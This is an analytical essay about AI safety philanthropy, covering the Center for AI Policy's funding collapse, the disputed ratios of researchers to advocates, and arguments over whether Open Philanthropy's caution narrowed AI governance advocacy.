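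These figures are weak evidence of the center's effect. Its 406 meetings over two years average about 50 a quarter, in a Congress with 535 members and, by Green-Lowe's count, about 250 committees and subcommittees. He said the center saw most of the staff responsible for AI about once a quarter, but at that average it could have seen only about 50 of them that often, though it was probably holding more meetings by 2025. He put the center's cost at about $2 million, or about $5,000 a meeting if the whole cost is assigned to the meetings. That would be good value if one meeting improved an important law, but not if staffers were only being polite. Green-Lowe argued that they were not, because senior staff met with the center repeatedly and asked for its advice.

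The Center for AI Policy endorsed Tom Kean Jr., a Republican congressman from New Jersey, after he pledged to promote AI safety. He later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their voluntary security commitments, in language that echoed the center's questionnaire for candidates. This suggests that someone in his office had read the questionnaire, but it isn't evidence that the letter changed anything. When asked whether the center had made a difference, a former employee said, "we don't really know."

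### How the money ran out

In 2024 several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe needed about 80 hours to recruit each employee but only one hour to raise the money for the salary. In 2025 the center's funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund, Macroscopic Ventures (another large funder in the field) and Scott Alexander all declined to support it. By May the center had $150,000 left and was spending $133,000 a month.

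Green-Lowe denied that he had planned badly, saying that ten people had seemed a conservative size given what donors were offering in 2024, but it was still a gamble. If the center had stayed at six people from January and its costs had fallen in proportion, it would have spent about $80,000 a month and saved over $200,000 by May. It could then have lasted until about mid-September. Green-Lowe was hoping for a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an earlier supporter, but that would not arrive until September or October. Staying small might therefore have kept the center open until its next chance of funding, but not much longer.

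The center appealed to the public for donations when it had less than a month of funding left. Michael Dickens, who had rated the center highly in *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, thought about it overnight and gave $10,000, enough to run the center for a little over two days. He guessed that institutional donors were too averse to political action, especially by a group that was open about the risk of extinction, but he acknowledged that the center might have flaws he could not see. Another reader did not want to give alone to a group that might close anyway, but would have pledged money on the condition that enough other people gave too.

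A third commenter argued that if all the major funders have turned down a group that is close to collapse, a small donor should suspect that the funders know something the donor doesn't. The commenter said funders hear things in private and have strong reasons not to publish criticism. If tax law or politics had been the only obstacle, the commenter would have expected the funders to recommend the center to less constrained donors.

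This is a sensible rule for a donor, but it reveals less about the center than it seems to. Green-Lowe reported that some funders had declined after hearing from third parties that the center was not a good use of money. If several funders had consulted the same skeptic, their refusals would reflect a single opinion.

### What the funders told the center

Green-Lowe published the final email he received from Open Philanthropy. In it, Open Philanthropy said it thought highly of the center's policy work and acknowledged some progress with policymakers. But the center had not cleared the funder's "especially high bar" for (c)(4) advocacy groups, which attracted few donations because of their political sensitivity and tax treatment. Open Philanthropy said several other groups were now doing great work and there were not enough donors for all of them. It also doubted the center's "political aptitudes"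 and thought its lobbying record was better than expected but still not strong enough. It saw the center's strengths as developing policy and, to some extent, educating officials, which an ordinary charity could do.

The email supports part of the complaint. Open Philanthropy held lobbying groups to a higher standard than other applicants, so a research group of equal quality might have received a grant. But its objections were about how well the center lobbied, and it compared the center with other advocates. It had already funded one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a larger Washington group and the one (c)(4) that the former employee found among Open Philanthropy's publicly listed AI grantees.

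In his May 2025 appeal, Green-Lowe wrote that none of the funders had specific criticisms they could share. That overstates his case, because Open Philanthropy had apparently made its decision by April, and its doubts about lobbying skill were specific, if brief. His complaint that the email contained no scores or benchmarks was stronger, because he never learned what standard a lobbying record had to meet to be "strong enough."

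Green-Lowe estimated that a 501(c)(3) charity could do about 40 percent of the center's work, or about $640,000 of its $1.6 million annual budget. He was setting up such a charity, and a private donor had pledged to support it, but the Internal Revenue Service had not approved the application when the center ran out of money.

Longview told the center that it was doing good work but that Longview's donors had more promising options in AI policy. Macroscopic Ventures gave no reason. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection in March 2024, and when Green-Lowe pressed its managers he heard two quite different objections:

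- One manager, who had worked at the center until February 2024, thought political advocacy as a whole was unpromising and that the center was not producing the results he wanted.
- Another worried that the center was blurring the unreliability of today's AI with the danger of human extinction, and that it would give up honesty for influence. Green-Lowe replied that it had recently published three articles openly stating its fear of extinction.

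The second manager feared that the center was too timid, the opposite of what Dickens suspected. Funders could therefore reject the center for being too blunt or too timid, so changing its message would not have satisfied them all.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's response is the hardest to reconcile with a general dislike of advocacy, because the fund had supported the center more than once and has supported several other (c)(4) groups. One of its recommenders, the people who advise it on grants, told the center that the fund could not support all the excellent American policy groups that had applied. Some other recommenders thought that rival groups had done more to change policy. But another admitted to not being a Washington insider and to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me," the weakness Green-Lowe saw in all the funders.

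### The former employee's explanation

The former employee began writing about the closure believing that funders broadly opposed advocacy. Several people familiar with the funders disagreed, saying that the center's own shortcomings explained most of its trouble and that no fixed quota for advocacy had held it back. The former employee came to accept that those shortcomings had mattered more than they had first seemed to.

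The center's worst mistake was probably hiring too fast. Some people were in jobs that did not suit them, the team lacked technical expertise, and a reorganization only partly fixed this. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two founding members left early. The former employee would not blame a funder for counting this against the center, which is more credible because it is an awkward thing for a former employee to concede. The former employee also noted that nobody consulted had called the center harmful overall, but the people consulted are anonymous, and some may have been close to the funders' decisions.

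On this account, funders were willing to support advocacy but set standards that few groups could meet, partly because they worried that a weak group would use up limited time with policymakers that a better one needed. But the former employee thought meetings were more likely to increase policymakers' interest. For example, Representative Bill Foster visited the center's demonstration day in February 2025, where university teams showed staffers the risks of AI, and he later attended other AI safety events.

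One congressman's calendar is too little evidence to show whether advocacy groups compete for staffers' time. Green-Lowe himself estimated that the average staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If so, a single half-hour meeting would use up all of that time, and the funders had good reason to care who got the meeting. This concern applies less to staffers who specialize in AI and have more time for it.

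Funders also feared that advocacy would backfire by making AI safety partisan or by helping to pass a flawed law that would be hard to repeal. The former employee agreed that this justified a higher bar for advocacy than for research, where failure usually just wastes effort, but thought the funders had set the bar too high. AI was becoming a political issue anyway, so keeping careful advocates out might not make it less partisan.

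One commenter thought Moskovitz and Holden Karnofsky were sincere but suspected that their ties to AI companies might have subtly biased their judgment. Both men stood to gain if certain companies did well, and Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president. The former employee thought it more likely that some major funders trusted the companies to behave responsibly and so considered it too early to lobby against their wishes. Another commenter asked why, if the center's failings explained its lack of money, hardly any large funder besides the Survival and Flourishing Fund had ever supported it.

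### Green-Lowe's case for advocacy

Green-Lowe made his argument about the whole field in seven posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025). He started with Congress, which he considered the only institution that could both overrule the largest AI companies and make decisions that last. A new president can cancel an executive order, and Congress can override a state law, but Congress rarely repeals its own laws.

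He then argued that good ideas do not spread by themselves, and that somebody has to turn a policy into a bill, explain it to busy staffers and answer the companies' lobbyists. In December 2024 he met with at least five offices that were very surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws do not cover AI developers. He also listed 11 "orphaned" policies, which researchers had proposed but nobody had drafted in detail or promoted.

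He compared staffing to a building crew. In a crew of 1,000, it makes sense for one worker to survey the land full-time, but in a crew of two, both should build. Similarly, he argued, research is useful in proportion to the number of advocates who can use it. Passing a law changes the companies' incentives directly. Persuading a legislator is one step away from that, drafting a bill is two, commenting on somebody else's proposal is three, and general theory is four. He thought most AI governance research was this remote.

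The comparison assumes that advocates know which policies to promote. Muehlhauser worried in 2020 that the wrong regulation might increase the risk, in which case research is needed to decide whether to advocate at all. Green-Lowe answered that the basic research was finished and that almost any AI policy would be a major improvement on having none. His view implies that the field should have moved its money to advocacy years ago. But if Muehlhauser is right, successfully lobbying for a bad bill would be worse than not lobbying, and the permanence of legislation, which drew Green-Lowe to Congress, would make the mistake last. The former employee suggested limiting that danger by writing an expiry date into the law.

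A commenter on the fourth post, *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, thought that the Biden administration's first steps to adopt some of the ideas had been enough to create lasting Republican opposition to a subject that had been fairly neutral. Another participant replied that Republicans opposed whatever Biden supported, but only weakly, and that some in Congress were working on AI whistleblower protection that week. The Senate's 99-to-1 vote that July to let states regulate AI fits the reply better, although such a vote is easier than one to create a federal licensing system.

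### Where the ratios come from

Critics of the funders often cite three figures from Green-Lowe and the former employee.

| Claim | What they counted | Numbers behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Three researchers for every advocate in US AI governance | Staff of American organizations, mainly by job title | 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates, in full-time equivalents |
| Less than 3 percent of AI safety money goes to advocacy | Public grants for direct lobbying, adjusted by guesswork | About $20 million out of perhaps $800 million a year |
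| Four academic researchers for every advocacy expert among grantmakers | Staff of five funders, from online biographies | 19 and 5, after weighting about 30 people |

Green-Lowe compiled the first count in a few hours from websites and LinkedIn, relying on what he called snap judgments about who works on AI governance. He did not publish the list, for privacy reasons, but offered to show it to people he trusted.

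The exact ratio is 3.6. He left out the 22 staff of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, and counting them as researchers would have raised the ratio to 4.0. He also left out his own ten employees because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would have lowered the ratio to 3.1.

The definition of advocacy matters much more. A think-tank analyst who spends most of the week briefing Senate staff has a researcher's job title. If 50 of the researchers had jobs like this and we counted them as advocates, there would be 152.5 researchers and 105.75 advocates, a ratio of 1.4. If 73 did, the two groups would be about equal.

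Green-Lowe allowed for some of this. He supposed that all the researchers spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and did it half as well as professionals, and he still found almost three researchers for each advocate. But he assumed that every researcher did a little advocacy, whereas the example above involves people who do little else. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, had credited most concrete progress to people working for years behind the scenes, and many of them probably have titles like "fellow" or "policy analyst."

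In 2026, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* repeated the figure as a ratio for "US AI safety." Green-Lowe's count covered only governance and left out technical safety researchers, so it does not support this broader claim.

The funding figure is less certain. The former employee looked through public grants without doing a full calculation and concluded that less than 2 percent went to direct advocacy, the kind (c)(4) groups do. Allowing for unreported grants, they were 90 percent confident that the true share was between 1 and 15 percent. Someone who knew the funders guessed 2.5 percent. Total spending on AI safety was also uncertain, between $400 million and $2 billion a year, so advocacy could have received between $4 million and $300 million. Some funders warn that they may not disclose political grants, so public records are least complete on the subject in dispute.

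This figure also depends on definitions. In a 2026 exchange under *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research*, a commenter argued that the line between research and advocacy matters more than the one between (c)(3) and (c)(4) groups, and named PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety nonprofit, among the charities that do advocacy. The person who replied agreed but defended the tax categories as a useful guide to who else can pay. An estimate limited to (c)(4)-type work leaves out most of what such charities do. The estimate also compares lobbying with all AI safety spending, including technical research. If governance received $200 million of the $800 million, the same $20 million would be 10 percent of governance money.

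### Did the funders know enough about politics?

Green-Lowe's sixth post attributed the imbalance to the grantmakers' backgrounds. He reviewed the AI safety grant staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. To count as an advocacy expert, a person needed several years of full-time work in politics or government, including a job that involved persuading people. He found one person who clearly qualified, five borderline cases and ten people with incidental experience. He counted each borderline case as half an expert and each of the ten as 15 percent of one, which gave him five experts. He counted 19 researchers by similar reasoning.

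Counting all five borderline cases as full experts would lower the ratio from 3.8 to 2.2, and counting them all as researchers would raise it to 8.6. Green-Lowe also included jobs that Longview was still trying to fill. Still, every version of the count shows few people with political careers. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after turning the center down.

These backgrounds did not necessarily cause the funding decisions. Green-Lowe thought he had ruled out the good reasons for preferring research, so he considered familiarity and friendship the most likely explanation. But a funder that sincerely believes research is more useful will also hire researchers. A better test would be whether Open Philanthropy's choices changed after it hired people with political experience. One grant manager warned Green-Lowe that public complaints like his could make such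 people harder to recruit.

In the seventh post, Green-Lowe argued that the five funders should publish scoring rules, which staff could override if they explained why. He had spent five years helping to run competitions for homelessness grants, in which applicants earned points under written rules, such as up to eight for providing as many apartments as they had promised. He found nobody on the funders' AI safety teams who had been a grantmaker at a mainstream foundation. Open Philanthropy had published criteria, including an applicant's track record and strategic judgment, but it weighed them "holistically."

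A grantmaker objected that groups would chase points, for example by booking hundreds of useless meetings. Green-Lowe replied that the rules could also score the quality of meetings. He thought scoring would correct a bias toward research, but it can only do that if someone decides how many Senate meetings are worth one good paper, which he and the funders disagree about. Funders can count a homeless shelter's results, but Green-Lowe admitted that AI policy gives almost no feedback until a catastrophe has happened or been avoided.

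A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once suggested measuring grants in "micro-dooms," each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A grant that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would be worth 100 micro-dooms. The same manager later decided that such estimates were too difficult and that grantmakers mostly had to use their judgment. Green-Lowe responded that people who cannot even roughly estimate a grant's value should support every plausible project in the best category, which he believed was advocacy, instead of picking among them. But choosing the best category requires the same kind of estimate.

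### Did Open Philanthropy keep people away from policymakers?

In a 2024 reply to Habryka, Akash, the commenter who had questioned Trevor Levin about advocacy in 2023, accused Open Philanthropy of doing more than withholding grants. He wrote that he had seen it "attempt to block or restrain" several efforts to explain AI risks plainly to policymakers. As he understood it, the funder thought the people involved were the wrong messengers, for example because they were too inexperienced, and that the possible harm was too great.

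Akash said he had seen this himself, so his comment is better evidence than rumor. But he did not name any of the efforts or say when they happened, and his comment does not show what he meant by "restrain." He could have meant declining to pay for a trip to Washington, which is ordinary grantmaking. He could also have meant advising a grantee to wait, which puts pressure on someone who depends on the funder, or asking an official not to take a meeting, which would be worse.

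He acknowledged that people with a strong grasp of the risks often had little or no policy experience, while people with policy experience had often only recently begun to think about advanced AI. He thought Open Philanthropy had systematically handled this tradeoff badly, but found it plausible that some of its gatekeeping had prevented harm. He also thought the blocking had become less severe, perhaps because Open Philanthropy had come to value direct advocacy more, or because the projects had found other donors.

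The Center for AI Policy began with four newcomers to politics who wanted to tell Congress about catastrophic risk. By 2025 it employed experienced lobbyists, but Open Philanthropy still doubted its political skill. Green-Lowe questioned whether the funder could judge that skill. Its grantmakers consulted people in Washington, but he believed that many of these advisers were junior, such as first-time congressional fellows.

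Akash's comment had some influence despite its lack of detail. Dickens was 80 percent confident in his low opinion of the funder's judgment, and wrote in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* that Akash and Habryka explained the reasons for it better than he could. One reader found Dickens's reluctance to support the funder's grantees bizarre, arguing that even if the funder's judgment was poor, its approval of a group was no reason to think the group was bad.

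## Did the funder's caution narrow what AI governance people studied and said?

Habryka and Akash thought the damage went beyond refused grants. They also worried that people who had funding, or hoped for it, learned to study and say only what the funder would find comfortable. Critics outside the AI safety community also accuse Open Philanthropy of narrowing the field, but their complaint is that its money pulled AI governance toward extinction scenarios and away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. The best-known version is an October 2023 Politico report, excerpted by the Living Library, on the fellows Open Philanthropy paid for in congressional offices and think tanks. AlgorithmWatch's *AGI and Longtermist Abstractions* cites the funder's spending as a sign of the same shift.

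The advocates say that among people who already worry about extinction, Open Philanthropy's money favored research, voluntary commitments by companies, quiet policy work and center-left respectability over confrontation, mass politics and outreach to conservatives.

### Two complaints about the same money

Both complaints can be true, but their remedies conflict. Suppose a funder supports 100 AI governance projects, 80 about catastrophe and 20 about present harms. Of the 80, 70 are research and quiet advice and 10 are campaigns. The outside critic objects to the 80 projects about catastrophe, and the advocate objects to the 70 that are research and quiet advice. If the funder moved 30 projects from research to campaigns, the advocate would be happier, but the outside critic would still see 80 projects about catastrophe, 40 of which would now be public campaigns.

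The two groups contradict each other more directly about Washington. Politico's critics thought Open Philanthropy had too much access to lawmakers, while Akash accused it of keeping people away from them. Both accounts can be true only if the funder helped some people reach lawmakers, such as a Horizon fellow who advises a senator discreetly, and discouraged others, such as a newcomer who wants to tell the senator that AI could kill everyone. Akash described roughly this pattern.

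Politico and Elmore nearly agree about AI companies. Politico mentioned topics that leading firms might prefer to keep off the agenda, and Elmore suspected that effective altruist funders avoided pause advocacy to protect their influence with those firms. In *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, a commenter raised Elmore's suspicion and thought it described an unhealthy dynamic, but also accused Politico of a history of bad-faith coverage.

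The outside complaint may have added to the caution the advocates dislike. Levin wanted advocates to avoid further alienating people who work on bias in AI, and many of the outside critics come from that field.

One participant in Habryka's October 2024 discussion defended the caution, saying they would give up a lot of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding for more political influence because AI companies now did most of the research that mattered. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy would have extremely little influence over who won general elections, and that hiding this tradeoff misled everyone who relied on the funder's judgment.

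Akash doubted that Open Philanthropy's caution had been worthwhile. He thought the funder had a poor reputation among many policy people and journalists, even though it had avoided so much to protect that reputation. He considered some of this unfair and attributed it to propaganda against anyone who worries about AI risk. But he also thought an impartial observer could reasonably find the funder evasive, full of conflicts of interest and reluctant to admit how much one billionaire constrained it.

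### How applicants learn what not to propose

Habryka claimed on the Aceso Under Glass podcast that since mid-2023 or early 2024, a grant had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation because staff could not argue for exceptions. In written comments from October 2024, he argued that staff could not say plainly which grants the donors disliked, because saying so might itself make people angry at Moskovitz. Applicants therefore had to guess, he said, and they dropped or softened whatever might look risky.

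Most of the narrowing comes from rejecting proposals that are safe but don't look safe. Suppose 50 proposals arrive, and the donor would approve all of them if he knew the applicants as well as the staff do. Twenty look safe on paper. The other 30 need an hour of explanation each, perhaps because the applicant writes bluntly online or has chosen a strange topic. If the donor can spare ten hours, staff can get 10 of the 30 approved, and the remaining 20 fail although nobody objects to them. The next year, some of those 20 applicants submit blander proposals, and anyone reading them would assume the applicants had always wanted to do that work.

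Some parts of this account have better evidence than others. Berger's higher bar for grants that needed the donors' attention fits the claim about exceptions, and Moskovitz's decision to be "less legible" fits the claim that staff could not speak plainly. But the claim that applicants adjusted rests mostly on what Habryka heard from other people.

Habryka reported that several organizations had told him about strong hints from Open Philanthropy that they might lose all their funding if they started working in certain areas. He said multiple staff members had confirmed to him that this was more or less the rule, with occasional exceptions when the area was a small part of a group's work. If so, these applicants were responding to a warning, not just guessing what the funder would accept. Habryka did not name the organizations that received the hints, but he believed that FAR AI, a research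 nonprofit, was unhappy that Open Philanthropy had pushed it away from research it considered important and toward recruiting and training people. This was his impression, not a statement by the group.

Habryka also expected staff to judge the value of grants less accurately in areas where the donors had strong opinions. In a late 2024 comment on lukeprog's post, he argued that this would happen because Open Philanthropy had to stay "in-sync" with Good Ventures, and long disagreements tend to pull two organizations apart. If he was right, a program officer might never feel constrained, having already come to doubt the grants the donors would refuse.

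Open Philanthropy answered the podcast only with a written response that the hosts read out, and listeners on LessWrong disagreed about who was responsible for the caution. One inferred from "the responses" that the staff could not evaluate unusual projects, and compared them to venture capitalists, who supposedly look for risky ideas but mostly back insiders. In this commenter's view, the donors could not judge unusual projects either, so they hired people who suited their taste, and those people chose grantees in the same way. Another listener objected that Habryka had blamed Good Ventures, not the staff. In the Aceso Under Glass discussion, Habryka rejected this defense too, saying he thought Open Philanthropy's overall effect was bad even apart from the donors' limits, though he was much less confident about that.

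Comparing the grants Open Philanthropy staff recommend to Good Ventures with those they recommend to other donors could help show whether the caution comes from Good Ventures or from the staff. The recommendations to other donors should be bolder if Good Ventures is holding staff back, and similar if staff are cautious themselves. Similar recommendations would still be ambiguous, because staff might protect Moskovitz's reputation even when advising someone else, as Habryka predicted. Moskovitz said that as far as he knew he did not get in the way of other donors at all. Open Philanthropy has both sets of recommendations but has not published a comparison.

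A simple comparison of grants before and after 2023 would also mix together several changes that happened around the same time. Habryka dated the change to the period when Holden Karnofsky was withdrawing from the leadership. One commenter, who considered Karnofsky the organization's most politically strategic leader, suspected that his departure was the cause. Another had read about four years of its grants and thought that almost all the ones likely to help with superintelligence came before Karnofsky left, but published no list that others could check. Open Philanthropy was also expanding its policy grants quickly in the same period.

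As evidence of a change, Habryka listed people who had created or shaped AI safety or the rationality community. He could not think of any who could still get money from Open Philanthropy, though it had supported almost everyone on the list, directly or indirectly, as recently as 2022. He later accepted at least one counterexample and explained that he meant money for the work these people considered most important. A commenter who counted himself among the early AI safety researchers called the claim obviously false, because many of those researchers had jobs at AI companies or in government and did not need grants. For most of the people on his list, Habryka was predicting that Open Philanthropy would refuse them, not reporting that it had.

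### Monoculture and "checking in"

Akash thought Open Philanthropy had created an "intellectual monoculture." He said the people around it felt pressure to stay in line, although everyone talked about valuing independent thought. By his account, they were expected to check with others before they said or did anything, and they were much quicker to criticize people for acting than for failing to act.

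Akash gave the example of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. He suspected that neither this statement nor many of the early public warnings by Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, would have happened if Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had been deeply part of Open Philanthropy's circle. He thought the culture there would not have encouraged such plans, and the two men would have had to write documents of ten pages or more to defend them.

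A member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, writing in a personal capacity, gave a very different account of the statement. The staff member called it disruptive and productive, and said people at Open Philanthropy had been excited about it and had spent a lot of time finding additional signatories before it came out. The account is probably secondhand, since the staff member joined the team after the statement's release, but it is specific and nobody in the exchange contradicted it.

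Both accounts could be accurate, since Akash's claim is about who would have thought of the statement and the staff member's is about who helped once it existed. The Center for AI Safety received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. If some of that money came before the statement, Hendrycks was closer to the funder than Akash implied, and the funding did not prevent the statement.

The statement is a poor test of the advocates' wider complaint because it asked for no law and accused no company. Siméon Campos and Daniel Schiff attribute much of its news coverage to the signatures of essentially all the heads of the leading AI companies (*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a book chapter). Open Philanthropy's staff gathered signatures for the statement, which shows they were willing to talk about extinction in public. That is little evidence of whether they would have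 helped with a statement that those executives refused to sign.

The staff member partly confirmed the habit of checking in, writing that people often asked Open Philanthropy what it thought of a proposed action, including people it did not fund, and that staff would tell them if they thought it might be counterproductive. The staff saw this as ordinary advice, but someone who depends on a funder, or hopes to, cannot easily ignore its advice. Suppose a campaigner thinks an open letter has a 60 percent chance of helping, and a program officer says it might backfire. If the officer's program pays the campaigner's salary, the campaigner may drop the letter for fear of losing that salary, without being persuaded. The staff member may still have been right that the advice was good.

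The staff member disagreed that there was a monoculture. They said the people working on AI had a range of opinions on just about every issue, none of them was happy with the status quo, and senior staff sometimes changed their minds after hearing from junior colleagues. But grantees see only the organization's decisions, so they could still conform even if its staff disagree with one another.

Finally, Akash claimed that Open Philanthropy's leaders had steered a lot of talent toward model evaluations, which test AI systems for dangerous abilities, and toward RSPs. He attributed this to a bias toward trusting the companies. He was relying on memory ("if I recall correctly") and cited no grants. Muehlhauser did list RSPs as an example of concrete progress on the worst risks, so at least one senior grantmaker valued them.

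The role of money in this is unclear. Habryka said that METR, a nonprofit known for evaluating AI models, had mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's funding to limit conflicts of interest, but another participant in the same discussion listed METR among the funder's main technical grantees. If Habryka was right, the funder's leaders influenced researchers more through argument and personal contact than through grants. Researchers who found the argument for evaluations convincing would have been influenced but not silenced.

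### What did Moskovitz concede?

In the Good Ventures discussion of June 2024, Moskovitz told Habryka there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions." He said he had not been aiming for one and would try to mitigate it if he could.

Moskovitz's concession was narrow. He was distinguishing Open Philanthropy from the people who worked there, many of whom he thought agreed with Habryka. He was relying on Habryka's reading of "their feelings and beliefs," which he trusted more than his own because he did not work in the office, so he was not reporting an observation of his own. The people in question also seem to have been staff, not grantees. Still, the remark shows that he found the effect plausible and did not want it. Habryka offered to send him examples as he noticed them.

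### How other movements did it

Campos and Schiff compare work on extreme AI risk with the climate and animal welfare movements. Those movements presented their causes early on as social problems, which gave ordinary people something to do, such as eating less meat or joining a protest. The founders of AI safety presented theirs mainly as a technical problem for researchers, so few people could contribute. The field ended up with expert members, a handful of wealthy donors and hardly any public following.

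One thing it gave up was the "radical flank effect," the influence that radical activists have on how people treat moderate ones. If the only group pressing an AI company is asking for independent audits, the company can call audits extreme. If a second group is demanding a halt to training, audits may look like a reasonable compromise. But opponents can also use the second group to discredit the first. Campos and Schiff say researchers have found both effects and still debate the balance between them.

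They also describe Henry Spira, an animal welfare campaigner who combined the two roles. He threatened companies such as Revlon and McDonald's with advertisements and demonstrations while meeting often with their employees, and he kept up the pressure until the companies made the changes he wanted. AI safety groups had friendly contacts with companies but little to threaten them with. Campos and Schiff suggest that those friendships may limit how much the field's main organizations fund work that AI executives would find too hostile.

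Open Philanthropy did not create this pattern. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, turned to AI risk in 2005, and it and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had established the technical approach well before Open Philanthropy made its first AI grants. Open Philanthropy added scale. Campos and Schiff put its total grants to the field at $330 million by 2023, spread over training, conferences, academic research and new organizations, and argue that this let it express its strategic preferences in many ways.

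They also mention other scholars' accusation of "near-monoculture," but they partly blame the rationality community for it. Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had pushed that community out. A reader who wants more variety in the field could therefore see Good Ventures' retreat from the rationalists as either a loss or an improvement.

Open Philanthropy also works on farm animal welfare, where it supported the ballot initiative behind Proposition 12. A commenter in the Good Ventures thread thought it was still funding corporate campaigns over chickens. Its staff and donors evidently had no general objection to putting public pressure on companies or asking voters for a law, so something about AI made them more careful. It may have been the friendships, but animal campaigners also had specific demands that Open Philanthropy was sure would help, and in 2020 Muehlhauser had no such list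 for AI.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

A shortage of good proposals would also produce a narrow set of grants. Muehlhauser gave this explanation for conservative work. A participant in Habryka's discussion said something similar about technical research outside the companies, calling it a small field with few exciting opportunities. But fear could cause the same shortage, as with the conservative proposals.

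In October 2025, Good Ventures changed its policy and said it would consider more right-of-center AI policy work, which created a better test of whether people had been holding back. If they had, applications for such work should have risen faster than applications in areas where nothing had changed. For example, if they went from 10 a year to 40 while other AI policy applications doubled, general growth would explain only about 20 of the 40. Some of the rest might come from people who had only just become interested, so interviews with the applicants would help to tell the two groups apart. Open Philanthropy has not published the counts.

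Legal limits can explain a shortage of lobbying, but not caution about tone, research topics or conference guests. Public charities have to report what they spend on lobbying, so the grantees' tax returns could show whether the limits held them back. The charity with a $2 million budget in the earlier example could spend $250,000 a year on lobbying. If ten such grantees each reported close to that, the legal limit would be the constraint. If each reported $25,000, a tenth of the limit, the cause would be fear, lack of interest or lack of money for lobbying. None of the people in this dispute has added up the figures, although most of them should be public.

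People may also have avoided confrontation because they did not think the situation called for it. Akash accepted this as a partial explanation. He guessed that Open Philanthropy's staff saw many ways AI could develop and mainly wanted smart people thinking about the problem. He himself thought the world was seriously off track and had to be told. Campos and Schiff date a similar division to around 2015, when people such as Karnofsky, who expected gradual progress and solvable technical problems, began to replace the more pessimistic founders.

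Muehlhauser addressed the suspicion that social pressure made people at Open Philanthropy state milder views than they held. Posting as lukeprog, he wrote that since 2010 he had believed, based on his own reasoning, that superintelligence built under anything close to current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. He became more agnostic when he took other people's opinions into account. He thought he differed from Yudkowsky mainly over how confident anyone could be about poorly understood technology, and less over what was acceptable to say. The fact that he wrote this publicly supports his account, but he was a funder, and a grantee might have felt less free to speak.

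An anonymous survey could help answer this. If grantees gave the same answers about a pause or about Anthropic anonymously as they did under their own names, their caution would be sincere. If 30 percent supported a pause publicly and 60 percent did anonymously, many would be hiding their opinions, and the survey would also need questions about whether they feared the funder, the companies or their colleagues. A funder can also make a field uniform without frightening anyone, by hiring and supporting only people who already agree with it. To detect that, the survey would need to include people whose applications failed. Nobody has published such a survey, and Habryka's proposal to ask Open Philanthropy's staff about the grants they could no longer make has not produced one.

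Muehlhauser's remaining explanation was comparative advantage. He wrote that many useful activities were impossible for Open Philanthropy or did not suit its strengths, and that a refusal did not reveal the reason for it. A protest group, like a conservative think tank, may be better off without Moskovitz's money. On this view, Open Philanthropy should be pleased when someone else funds the protest, and its grantees should feel free to take that money. Habryka's account, by contrast, implies that grantees would avoid such work whoever paid for it.

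The useful cases are grantees that ran campaigns with other donors' money and then applied to Open Philanthropy again. The Center for AI Safety's work on SB 1047 is one possible case, but the experience of a single well-connected group cannot show how the others were treated. Nobody has published renewal rates for the rest.

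## Did the funder owe the field money, or an explanation?

Open Philanthropy's caution may have narrowed AI governance work without wronging anyone, since every donor narrows a field by choosing what to support. Critics who say it did wrong make three claims, often together. They say Good Ventures should have funded the work it declined, the funders should have said plainly what they would not fund, and Open Philanthropy should not have discouraged people from building other sources of money. A reader can reject one of these claims and accept the others. Someone who thinks Moskovitz and Tuna may spend their fortune as they like can still object if an applicant wastes a year on a proposal that had no chance.

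### Should Good Ventures have paid?

Many people in the Good Ventures thread thought the funder owed the field nothing. One commenter said Moskovitz gave more to the commenter's favorite causes than anyone else in the world, and would still do so after the cuts. In a separate post praising Good Ventures, a co-founder of several organizations it had supported described years of asking very rich people for money, almost always without success. The co-founder's team once spent a day hosting a wealthy guest who then gave £5,000. The co-founder probably disagreed with Good Ventures' decision to narrow its focus, and expected to lose out because of it, but thought praise should outnumber criticism by about 99 to 1.

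Another commenter argued that the cuts might be healthy. The commenter thought it proper for projects to be supported by people who wholeheartedly believe in them, and expected that the best of the dropped work would probably attract such donors. A reluctant donor is also a risk to a grantee, because they are likely to leave at the first sign of trouble. The commenter was nervous that some great projects would be hurt before they found new donors, and the argument depends on there being believers with enough money.

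Moskovitz had complained that people blamed him "even for the things we don't do." Habryka replied that omissions are real acts, and that some deserve blame and others praise, although people judge them differently from other acts. He compared Good Ventures to a manager who hires too many people without setting up the training and culture to absorb them, and who is to blame if the new employees ruin the company. In his view, Good Ventures had put millions of dollars into growing effective altruism and AI safety while neglecting the institutions that let those communities argue sensibly and coordinate.

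The argument is that a donor who creates a need by paying for one thing has some responsibility for meeting it, not that a rich donor must fund everything good. It is therefore stronger for some of the declined work than for the rest. It fits conservative policy groups fairly well, if Good Ventures' other grants helped to build a field whose contacts were mostly left of center. It hardly fits pause campaigns, because paying for research did not create the need for protests, and it doesn't fit insect welfare at all.

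The answer also depends on how people think about responsibility. Someone who judges choices only by their results will see little difference between causing a loss and declining to prevent one, and many effective altruists reason roughly this way. One commenter suggested that Moskovitz instead thought being responsible for the consequences of his own actions mattered in itself. Moskovitz agreed that this was part of his view. He told Habryka he had long taken for granted that he would not live up to Habryka's values, and was "only trying to get back into integrity with my own."

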